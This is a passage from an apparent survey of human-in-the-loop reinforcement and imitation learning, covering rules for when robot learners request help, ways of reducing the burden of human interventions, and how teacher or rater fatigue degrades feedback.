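Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stall rule called SPARQ. At each step, the learner estimates how its performance has changed, for example from its average score or its distance from the goal. It asks for help if all three of these conditions hold:

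- Performance has fallen by more than a set amount, or has not improved for P steps.
- Some of the request budget remains.
- The waiting period since the last request has ended.

The teacher's answer replaces the learner's action, the budget falls by one, and a new waiting period begins. Each request also reduces the learner's reward slightly, here by 0.05. Muraleedharan and J H recommend setting P to between one and two times the typical episode length, and adjusting the waiting period until the number of requests matches the budget.

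The rule was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a table. A program acted as the teacher, and each learner trained for 50,000 steps.

| When the learner asks | Final success rate | Share of budget used | Return after subtracting request costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

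Muraleedharan and J H emphasise that SPARQ matched the success rate of constant asking with half the requests, but random asking also matched it, with slightly fewer requests than SPARQ. At the cost per request they chose, constant asking had the highest return after costs and SPARQ the lowest of the three methods that asked. A higher cost would eventually make constant asking less worthwhile, but SPARQ would still rank below random asking, which made fewer requests and had a higher return. The differences are small, and the researchers leave a test over many repeated runs to future work, so the experiment doesn't establish that SPARQ is worse than random asking. However, the random-asking result shows that SPARQ's saving could have come from asking less often rather than from choosing well when to ask.

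The rule could make little difference in this task because an answer about one cube teaches much the same lesson as an answer about any other. The arm receives the cube's position on the table and chooses a position to move to, so the right action is essentially to copy the numbers it received. The learner that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per successful grasp, which suggests that each attempt lasted a step or two. Muraleedharan and J H likewise attribute the success of random asking to the simplicity of the task. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, and argue that its even spread of requests would tire a person less, but no people took part.

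A stall rule can trigger needless requests at the end of training, because a learner that succeeds every time can't improve and so looks stuck. Muraleedharan and J H saw some requests after the learner had mastered the task, and suggest blocking further requests once the success rate has stayed above a set level. The rule also detects when learning has stalled but not which state is causing the trouble. If the robot fails only over the shelf of glasses, a stall may trigger a request while the robot is doing something easy. A designer could allow requests only during a stall and use a novelty or importance rule to choose the state in which to ask.

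### What a mathematical guarantee can offer

All these rules depend on thresholds that someone has to tune. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simpler problem, a learner can ask rarely without such thresholds. Questions arrive one at a time, and the learner has to assign each to one of N categories. It can guess or call an expert, who is always right but costly. If it guesses, nobody tells it whether it was right.

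Suppose the robot has to put light cups on the left and heavy ones on the right, but doesn't know where the dividing line is. An expert has said that cups of 100 and 140 grams go left and that one of 200 grams goes right. A cup of 120 grams must go left, because it lies between two cups that do. A cup of 170 grams could go either way, so the robot asks. If each cup has several measurements instead of just a weight, the robot draws the tightest convex shape around the known examples of each category, like a rubber band around pins. It sorts a new cup by itself if the cup's measurements fall inside one of these shapes, and asks the expert otherwise.

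This program never makes a mistake if its assumptions hold, and it asks less and less. For one measurement, Réveillard and colleagues prove that the average number of calls to the expert in T questions is at most:

2 × N × ln(T + 1)

With two categories, that is about 28 calls in the first 1,000 questions and 55 in the first million. No other method can beat this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

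The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- Questions arrive independently from a distribution that doesn't change.
- Each category occupies a convex region, so anything between two members is also a member.
- The expert never makes a mistake.

A reinforcement learner breaks the independence assumption almost by definition, because its actions determine which state comes next and its policy changes as it learns. Réveillard and colleagues show that this assumption is essential. If an opponent could choose the questions, it could keep picking cups near the dividing line, and any program would have to keep asking the expert or risking mistakes at a steady rate. The convexity assumption may fail too. When the demonstrated states form a ring, the program would answer confidently in the middle, where Chernova and Veloso's learner would ask. The program is right if the middle is no different from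 the ring around it, but wrong if the glasses are there.

The saving also shrinks as the number of measurements, d, grows, because the number of questions needed before the shapes cover much of the space grows exponentially with d. For 20 measurements, e^20 is about 485 million. The researchers also offer a program that asks fewer questions. It asks until it has a good estimate of the centre of each category, then always guesses the category with the nearest centre. Its guarantee requires the categories to form tight, well-separated clusters.

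For practical use, they let the program guess outside the shapes when one shape is much closer than the next:

guess if distance to nearest shape ≤ τ × distance to next nearest

The setting τ runs from 0, which gives the cautious program, to 1, at which the program almost never asks for advice once it has seen every category. Réveillard and colleagues tested this version on questions from the website Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups that share an answer, and it lost less reward over time than the three alternatives they tried. They have not proved a guarantee for it, and they chose the best τ after seeing the results, so this version again depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

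In their scoring, a correct guess earned 1 point, asking the expert lost 1 and a wrong guess lost 10. If p is the probability that a guess is right, guessing earns p − 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is better than the −1 for asking only when p is above 9/11, or about 82%. If a wrong guess lost 100 points instead of 10, this threshold would rise to about 98%. A learner should be less willing to guess early in training, because the expert's answer then also improves its later choices.

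### Matching the rule to the task

The choice of rule depends mainly on whether the learner can undo its mistakes and whether the teacher will be watching anyway. The table combines simulation results with the researchers' explanations for them. There is no strong evidence that any of the rules works well with human teachers across several tasks.

| Task | Rule to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few mistakes are very costly, and the teacher is watching anyway | Teacher corrects important mistakes | Many hours of watching |
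| A few mistakes are very costly, and the teacher can look up when asked | Learner asks in important states, teacher decides whether to advise | The learner misses dangers it has never met |
| Most mistakes are reversible | Uncertainty | Questions about choices that don't matter |
| The learner moves to a setting with new objects or situations | Novelty | Questions that the teacher can't answer |
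| The learner imitates a teacher and receives no reward | Distance and confidence checks together | Endless questions where the teacher is inconsistent |
| The task is simple and most states teach the same lesson | Random asking at a low rate | Poor timing if the task turns out to be harder |
| Training is long and the learner sometimes gets stuck | Stall rule, combined with a rule for choosing the state | Requests after the learner has mastered the task |
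| Independent items need sorting by one or two measurements | Convex shapes around known examples | Wrong answers if the categories are not convex |

An importance rule should not be the only protection against a serious accident. A new learner's Q-values can't reflect a danger it has never experienced, and a moving robot may not have time to wait for advice, so a person may need to take control.

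With any of these rules, the threshold will probably need adjusting during training. Q-values usually grow as the learner discovers rewards, so a gap of 0.1 may be large in the first hour and tiny in the tenth. The planner can run the rule for a short trial without sending requests to the teacher, count how many the learner would have made, and adjust the threshold until the number fits the budget. Repeating the count periodically will show whether the learner is asking too often or has stopped asking while still making mistakes.

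## Handing control of a robot to a person

When a robot arm is already swinging towards a shelf of glasses, the teacher may have to intervene. Doing so protects the glasses and shows the learner how to recover. As well as steering the arm, the teacher has to spend time stopping other work, reaching the controls and seeing what has gone wrong.

Much of the research on interventions, including Chernova and Veloso's, is imitation learning without a reward, so it is not strictly reinforcement learning. It raises the same problem of demands on people's time, because a person with limited time still has to watch the robot, step in and hand control back.

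### Why a robot drifts away from its demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The teacher records demonstrations, and the learner trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. This works well only where the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet.

If the robot makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one in a 100-step task. If the mistake moves the arm 5 centimetres too close to the glasses, the robot is in a state that a skilled teacher never visited, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back. The robot is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further off course. Recording more demonstrations of the same smooth movement would not help much.

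DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, deals with this by collecting the teacher's actions in the states that the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. It has four steps:

1. The learner trains a policy on the first demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task, with the learner choosing at least some of the actions.
3. The teacher gives the correct action for every state the robot reaches.
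4. The learner adds these answers to its data, retrains and tries again.

In the second step, the robot carries out the teacher's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise. The designer usually lowers β after each round, so the learner gradually gets more control.

DAgger is demanding for a human teacher. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that the teacher has to label each state, and that people act partly from memory, so they may label the same state differently. The controls can also feel wrong. When β is 0, a driving teacher turns the wheel and the car doesn't respond. When β is higher, control switches at random between the teacher and the policy, which can feel like a delay in the steering and lead the teacher to overcorrect.

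### When the person decides to take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead gave the teacher uninterrupted control. The learner drives until the teacher thinks it is in danger. The teacher then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control with a button. HG-DAgger adds only the teacher's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each learner started with 10,000 demonstrated actions and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and behavioural cloning policies had one collision each, and left the road once and six times respectively.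 The researchers caution that they had too little data from the real car for firm conclusions.

Their comparison counts only the teacher's recorded actions, which favours HG-DAgger because it leaves out the time spent watching between interventions. Watching takes up more of the session as the learner improves. In the final round, the learner needed so little help that the teacher recorded fewer than 2,000 actions. The teacher also has to notice danger and react in time, so the method doesn't suit tasks where things go wrong too quickly.

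Kelly and colleagues also used the interventions to get a threshold for the learner's uncertainty. They trained several neural networks as the learner and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' proposed actions varied. They recorded this value each time the teacher took over, then averaged the last quarter of the recorded values to set the threshold. In simulation, a car that started in a state with uncertainty above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it. The researchers used the threshold to assess the finished policy, but a similar one could trigger a robot's requests for help.

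### Fewer and longer interventions

A robot that decides when to ask for help may interrupt the person too often. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the learner's action would differ from the teacher's by more than a threshold. If so, the teacher takes over until the predicted difference falls below that threshold. When the difference hovers around the threshold, control can switch between the robot and the teacher every few steps.

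*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a high threshold for starting an intervention and a lower one for ending it. The gap between the two keeps control from constantly switching between the robot and the person.

Suppose the difference between the robot's and the teacher's actions, in centimetres, changes as shown below. With one threshold, the teacher has control whenever the difference is above 5. With two thresholds, the teacher takes control when the difference rises above 5 and keeps it until the difference falls below 2.

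| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (cm) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| One threshold | Robot | Person | Robot | Person | Robot | Person | Robot | Robot |
| Two thresholds | Robot | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |

With one threshold, the teacher performs only three actions but control changes hands six times. With two, the teacher performs seven actions and control changes hands twice, because the robot resumes at step 9. Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden as:

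burden = L × C + D

Here C is the number of context switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the teacher performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. The burden in the example is 6L + 3 with one threshold and 2L + 7 with two, so two thresholds are better whenever a switch takes longer than one action. If L is 20 because the teacher has to walk across a room, adding the second threshold reduces the burden from 123 to 47.

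LazyDAgger also no longer uses the classifier's prediction to decide when the learner should resume control. While the teacher is in control, the method compares the learner's proposed action directly with the teacher's actual one. It also adds small random errors to the teacher's movements during training, so that the training data include recoveries from more states.

In three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as the teacher, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer context switches (transfers of control between the robot and the teacher) than SafeDAgger and performed at least as well. In one task, this reduced the teacher's burden however long a switch took. In the other two, it did so only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in one and 7.6 in the other.

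The researchers also tested the two rules with a person and a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of fabric. The robot succeeded in eight of ten attempts with LazyDAgger's rule and two of ten with SafeDAgger's. With LazyDAgger's rule, the person performed more actions (43, compared with 34), but control switched less often (21 times, compared with 53). By the formula, LazyDAgger had the lower burden if a switch took more than 0.28 actions, and nearly any switch involving a person would. The policy didn't learn during these attempts, so they show that longer interventions can help finish a task, but not whether they help training.

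### Asking when a state is new or risky

A robot can also fail in a familiar state. A robot lowering a ring onto a peg may have seen the position many times and still be likely to jam the ring. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the learner estimate both novelty and risk.

To estimate novelty, the learner trains five neural networks on different samples of the teacher's data. They tend to propose similar actions in familiar states and different ones in new states, so the variance of their proposals serves as the novelty score. To estimate risk, the learner trains another network to predict whether its current policy will complete the task:

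risk = 1 − estimated probability of success

The robot hands control to the teacher when either score is above its threshold. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to the teacher's and the risk has fallen below the median for states it has visited.

The planner sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps. The learner then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states it has visited would score above each one, and recalculates them after every attempt. Because the budget applies to each score separately, the total can reach about twice the budget. In a simulated test with a 1% budget, the request rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

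The budget also limits only how often interventions start. The burden depends on how long they last as well:

burden = C × (L + I)

In this version, C is the number of interventions, L is the combined time of both switches, and I is the average number of actions per intervention. It gives the same total as LazyDAgger's formula for the same session, but using C from one version with L from the other would give the wrong total.

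In the simulated test, a robot had to pick up a ring and put it on a peg. A person gave 30 demonstrations and then used a keyboard to help during 10,000 steps of training. The table leaves out the demonstrations.

| Method | Interventions in training | Actions by the person | Successes alone, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
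| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy but used about four times as many human actions as LazyDAgger, with almost the same number of interventions. Its burden on the person was therefore higher than LazyDAgger's, no matter how long it took to switch control. It was lower than SafeDAgger's only if the two switches in an intervention together took longer than about 10.5 actions. HG-DAgger's figures leave out the time the person spent watching the robot, which was the whole of training.

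The extra help may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's success, but probably not all of it. A version that handed over control based only on risk succeeded 49 times with 2,555 human actions, while a version that did so based only on novelty succeeded just as often with 936. A fairer comparison would give every method the same amount of the person's time.

The researchers also trained a real surgical robot to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teacher intervened 27 times with ThriftyDAgger and 31 times with HG-DAgger, but performed more actions with ThriftyDAgger (347 against 301). ThriftyDAgger's main advantage was that nobody had to watch for trouble between its requests for help.

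### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots on the ring task. When using the methods in which the robot asks for help, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signalled that a robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and had no time to play. Each session lasted 350 steps, and participants tried the four methods in random order.

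| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Pairs found | Seconds controlling robots | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | 533 | 793 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 | 613 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 | 610 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 | 626 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of effort and performance. Participants also rated mental demand and frustration lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. SafeDAgger frustrated people because its frequent requests, often about very similar states, kept interrupting the game.

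Participants had about 34% more time away from the controls with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, but they found 58% more pairs in the card game. This fits the idea that interruptions harm people's other work by more than the time they take up, although averages from ten people can't establish the cause. Even with the best method, people spent 58% of the session controlling three robots at this level of skill, and played the card game in the remaining time.

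### When several robots ask at once

The robots in this study waited in a queue, and participants helped them in the order in which they had asked. The average request rate can hide how long such a queue becomes. Suppose that one person supervises eight cup-sorting robots, each of which needs two minutes of help once an hour. That is only 16 minutes of work, and if the requests arrive at least two minutes apart, no robot has to wait. The result is very different when they arrive together:

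| Robots asking together | Person's work | Longest wait | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 56 minutes |

For n robots that each need s minutes of help, the total waiting time is:

waiting time = s × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Going from four robots to eight doubles the person's work but more than quadruples the total wait. Robots that share a policy are likely to request help at the same time, because they may all have trouble with a new kind of cup. The planner could stagger the robots' starts so that they don't all reach the difficult step together. If the learner can retrain quickly, it could also apply the first answer to the whole group before the person moves on, which might make some of the other requests unnecessary.

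### Allocating people to a fleet

Companies including Amazon, Waymo and Zoox already use remote operators to help robots that are stuck or at risk. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to assign a few people to many robots that share a policy and learn from every intervention.

Fleet-DAgger gives each robot a priority score at every step. Anyone who is free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score, but a robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is available. Once a person starts helping a robot, they stay for a minimum time to prevent rapid switching, and longer if the robot's priority is still high.

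The researchers' preferred scoring rule, C.U.R., gives priority to robots that can't continue, such as those that have fallen over, then to robots that are uncertain what to do, and then to those at high risk of failure. Early in training, however, the rule leaves fallen robots where they are so that people can spend their time demonstrating good actions. Putting a robot back on its feet would not help train the policy, and a poor policy would soon make it fall again.

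To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort, where M is the number of people and N is the number of robots:

return on human effort = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total time spent helping)

The score is the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per person, apart from the added 1, which avoids division by zero. It works well for comparing rules when the staff and robots stay the same. It is less suitable for deciding how many people to hire, because adding people who do nothing raises M and therefore the score. It also leaves out time spent waiting for requests.

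In the main tests, 100 simulated robots trained for 10,000 steps, with ten programs acting as the teachers. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. During training, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rules and achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort.

The advantage was less consistent when the researchers tested the trained policies. The robots then ran for another 10,000 steps with people available only to reset them.

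| Task | Random allocation | Uncertain robots first | C.U.R. | Simulated teacher in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

The figures are successful completions, averaged over three training runs. The researchers set random allocation to use about as much teaching time as C.U.R., but it produced a better policy for turning the cube and one almost as good for two-legged walking. Some of C.U.R.'s advantage during training must therefore have come from keeping robots moving rather than from teaching them better. That advantage still matters to a company that earns money from its robots while they learn.

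Adding simulated teachers for 100 walking robots improved performance up to a point. With one teacher, the robots fell faster than the teacher could reset them. Twenty-five teachers did about as well as 50, and ten gave the highest return on human effort. That return was also higher when interventions lasted at least five steps than when the minimum was one step, which ended help too soon, or 20 steps, which kept teachers with robots that no longer needed them.

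In a physical test, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms that pushed a cube to a target. C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people choose differently when several actions are equally good. The learner's uncertainty then appears high and triggers a request for help, even though any of those actions would work.

The fleet experiments assume that a person can switch to another robot and understand its situation instantly. If taking over requires 20 seconds of looking at camera images, a minimum intervention length of a few steps would waste most of the person's time. A planner should measure this delay before choosing the minimum.

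### Learning the rule for asking

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds automatically, but its designers chose novelty and risk as the reasons for the robot to ask for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead have the robot learn when a teacher would step in. Their method, AIM, starts with one or two attempts in which the teacher watches and corrects the robot, as in HG-DAgger.

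The learner then trains a neural network to score its planned actions. In states where the teacher has acted, the target score is −1 for the teacher's action and +1 for the learner's action if the two differ clearly. High scores also spread back to earlier states, much as reward does in Q-learning, so the robot can ask for help before it gets into trouble. Without this step, success in the driving test below fell from 82% to 57%.

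With AIM, the robot asks a person to take over when its action's score is higher than 95% of the scores for states in which it has acted alone. As the robot's policy comes to match the teacher's, fewer of its actions get high scores. In a driving simulator, AIM's request rate was below ThriftyDAgger's for the first 4,000 steps.

Cai and colleagues used trained programs as teachers, with no people or real robots. They allowed each method 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention. Every step counted toward this limit when the teacher decided when to step in, because the teacher had to watch throughout, but only the steps under the teacher's control counted when the robot asked for help.

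| Method | Who starts an intervention | Total training steps | Steps controlled by the teacher | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Teacher | 2,000 | 900 | 61% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9,500 | 2,000 | 58% |
| AIM | Robot | 7,700 | 1,900 | 82% |

AIM almost matched the teacher's own success rate of 84%. The teacher did 24% of the driving over the whole run with AIM, compared with 21% with ThriftyDAgger, but the learner learned more from each step of help with AIM.

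The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on treating a step of watching as equal to a step of driving. AIM's teacher drove for more than twice as many steps as HG-DAgger's, and a person would also need time to get ready at each request. AIM could still be much better for someone with other work to do, but the experiment doesn't measure how much time it would save them.

### Interventions with a reward on real robots

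A learner that only copies can't discover a better method than its teacher's. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly notes that pure imitation can't keep improving by trial and error. HIL-SERL, a method for training real robots, therefore combines interventions with reinforcement learning. It starts with demonstrations, then lets the robot practise for a reward while a person can take over at any time. The learner stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and its own practice, so it can reuse them.

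HIL-SERL has achieved high success rates on various real tasks, but its teacher has to intervene throughout training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tries to reduce this labour, describes several situations in which the robot needs help. In one, wrong Q-values repeatedly send the robot away from its target object. In another, the robot is exploring normally but is about to hit an obstacle or get stuck.

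The reward that follows an intervention can also mislead the learner. Suppose the cup-sorting arm swings towards the glasses, the teacher takes over, and the cup lands in the correct bin. The learner receives a reward of 1 and may credit part of it to the dangerous swing. *ReF-HIL* (2026) identifies this problem and describes several ways to make better use of interventions. Some methods penalise the behaviour that led the person to step in, while others give the person's action a higher value than the one it replaced.

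*UniIntervene* (2026) reports the human intervention rate on five tasks with a real robot arm, which people controlled with a SpaceMouse, a kind of 3D joystick. The researchers added their automatic intervention method to HIL-SERL and compared the result with the original HIL-SERL and with a version that predicts failures.

| Method | Average success rate | Average human intervention rate | Range across tasks |
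|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 28.7% to 49.8% |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% | 20.4% to 30.9% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 10.0% to 24.1% |

Human interventions fell by 57%, and the intervention rate was lower on all five tasks. Success rose by 7 percentage points on average. Failure prediction also reduced interventions, but the robot completed fewer tasks, so a lower intervention rate alone doesn't show that a method uses human help well.

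*Res-HIL* (2026) trained a robot to put a peg in a hole and tracked the share of recorded steps under human control. Each step took the same time whoever was in control, so this was also the share of practice time that a person spent steering. On the easier version of the task, the share fell as training went on and stayed below HIL-SERL's. On the harder version, people had to help for longer, but the share was still generally lower than HIL-SERL's. The new method also reached high success rates sooner, although HIL-SERL eventually performed about as well.

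Multiplying this share by the length of training gives the minutes of steering. Suppose a robot practises for three hours and the teacher controls it for 50% of the first hour, 25% of the second and 10% of the third. The teacher steers for 51 minutes in total. But a teacher who also has to watch for trouble is busy for all three hours, even when they steer very little.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) hands more of the teacher's work to a program that learns alongside the robot and decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person remains available to take over for safety. If that person has to keep watching the robot, a lower intervention rate makes the job easier but not much shorter. They can do other work only if the robot can detect most problems itself and stop safely until someone arrives.

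## Planning for teachers who tire

A teacher might give 80 judgements in the first ten minutes of a session and only eight in the last ten. The teacher may be too tired to watch and decide as well as before, or may be bored and reluctant to continue, though still able to. The learner may also be doing so well that there is little left to say. The planner has to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because a tired teacher needs a rest, a bored one needs a change, and a satisfied one needs neither.

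### Telling the causes apart

Feedback may drop because the teacher is tiring or because the learner is making fewer mistakes. The share of mistakes that the teacher flags can help separate these causes. Suppose the learner makes 100 mistakes in the first ten minutes and 10 in the last ten. A teacher who flags 80 of the early mistakes and eight of the late ones has caught 80% both times and is still as attentive. If the teacher flags only three of the late mistakes, they have started to miss a larger share.

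If the learner makes too few mistakes for this comparison, the planner can deliberately introduce some, for example by having the robot follow an older, worse policy for a few harmless attempts. The table shows the expected result for each cause.

| What to check | Tired teacher | Bored teacher | Satisfied teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mistakes caught | Falls | Falls | Stays about the same |
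| Response to planted mistakes | Slow or wrong | Slow at first, then good | Prompt and correct |
| Effect of a rest | Feedback recovers | Feedback recovers briefly, if at all | Little change |
| Effect of a new task | Little change | Feedback recovers | Feedback rises while the learner is a beginner |

Real teachers won't always fit a single category. A satisfied teacher may stop watching and miss a planted mistake, and someone can be both tired and bored. Teachers can also lose hope of improving the learner, as most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers did. Researchers could identify this loss of hope more easily from a short interview than from a log of key presses.

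Harder questions can also make a teacher seem tired. A learner that queries the teacher when its uncertainty is high will send harder cases as it improves, so even a fresh teacher may make more mistakes late in training. To detect tiredness, the planner has to compare answers to questions of similar difficulty.

### Five months with Cobot

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report an experiment in which feedback from real users fell over a much longer period. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online world where people met and talked through text. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it with a typed command. Cobot also treated some of the community's ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker signals.

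Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest or never had much, and 218 of the 254 gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments. One person, User M, gave 594, or 19% of the total.

The average reward and the total amount of feedback, praise and punishment combined, both fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest this happened because people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an amusing feature could become irritating, and because users who were satisfied with Cobot's behaviour saw no need to keep rewarding it.

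User M's behaviour fits the second explanation. This user liked "roll calls", a word game in which people join in with a phrase, and Cobot's learned policy for User M chose them with a probability of 0.99, which left little to correct. User S also gave less feedback over time, but the policy for User S chose the favourite action, a comment on the mood of the room, with a probability of only 0.38. Although this is well above the 0.11 expected by chance, it is weaker evidence that the user had nothing more to teach.

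Isbell and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and it seems an unlikely cause here because even User M gave only about four pieces of feedback a day. The experiment shows more clearly that reward from people is a poor measure of a learner's progress, since it can fall while the learner gets better at doing what those people want.

### Keeping trainers engaged

TAMER trainers also tend to give a lot of feedback early and very little later, according to earlier work summarised in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues. Sophie's teachers did the opposite for most of their training, so the decline is common but not inevitable.

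One way to hold a trainer's interest is to have the learner give the trainer information. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues) aimed to obtain more and better feedback this way. A fuller study that followed, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), compared showing trainers how well the learner was performing with showing them how uncertain it was.

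Both displays led people to train longer and give more feedback. The uncertainty display drew the most feedback, but its learners performed worse. The performance display led to substantially better learners. People may work to improve whatever the screen shows them, and a learner can become more certain without becoming more skilled.

A planner who wants to save human effort should be careful with both displays, because longer training takes more effort from the teacher. The performance display is worth using if the learner improves more per minute of teaching, or if the planner wants a better learner and the teacher is glad to stay. An increase in feedback doesn't show that either condition is met.

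### Signs of drift in data labelling

People who label data for machine learning do work similar to a teacher's for weeks at a time, and the software often records every answer. These records are indirect evidence of how teachers tire, because a labeller judges fixed items and doesn't watch a learner respond.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three students to label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. All three were native speakers. After a practice round, they worked separately through seven batches of 500 tweets.

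The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The score fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two students chose the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. The tweets' length and language mix did not explain the fall.

The students also became more likely to repeat the same label, which can be a sign of answering without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the students and weak for the third.

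These runs are still short. Someone who chose randomly among the three main labels, in the dataset's overall proportions, would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. A slightly less even mix of labels could therefore lengthen the runs even if attention didn't drop. To rule this out, a planner can shuffle each person's answers within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

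The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's answer to the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three answered within a minute and 0.65 when they answered more than a day apart. The gaps were much longer in later batches, when the students had coursework deadlines, so the study can't separate the effect of the gap from that of weeks of repetitive work. Students who answered within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together, and if they talked, they would agree more without necessarily being more accurate.

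Working speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between answers fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest increase in speed came while agreement was still high. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend setting a time window for each batch and monitoring run lengths, but they did not test whether either would have kept agreement high.

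A more worrying possibility is that difficult working conditions push everyone's feedback in the same direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers to train it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support.

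If a fraction f of the comparisons come from affected raters, and strain makes those raters more likely by δ to choose the supportive answer, the overall preference shifts by:

shift = f × δ

If 20% of the comparisons are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Collecting ten times as many comparisons under the same conditions would not reduce it, whereas random mistakes would largely cancel out.

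The paper proposes a test but does not measure an effect. Its figures are illustrations, and most of the evidence it cites about strain comes from content moderation, where people view violent or abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for supportive answers will grow with a rater's exposure to distressing material, but an outsider would need company records to check this. They say it would count against their hypothesis if answers stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. A planner could run the same check on a teacher's log.

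### What a tired answer is worth

The earlier formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer shows how quickly mistakes reduce its value.

| Accuracy | Bits per answer | Answers needed to match one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 18 |

When a teacher's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, each answer loses almost half its information. If accuracy falls to 70%, the loss is more than three-quarters.

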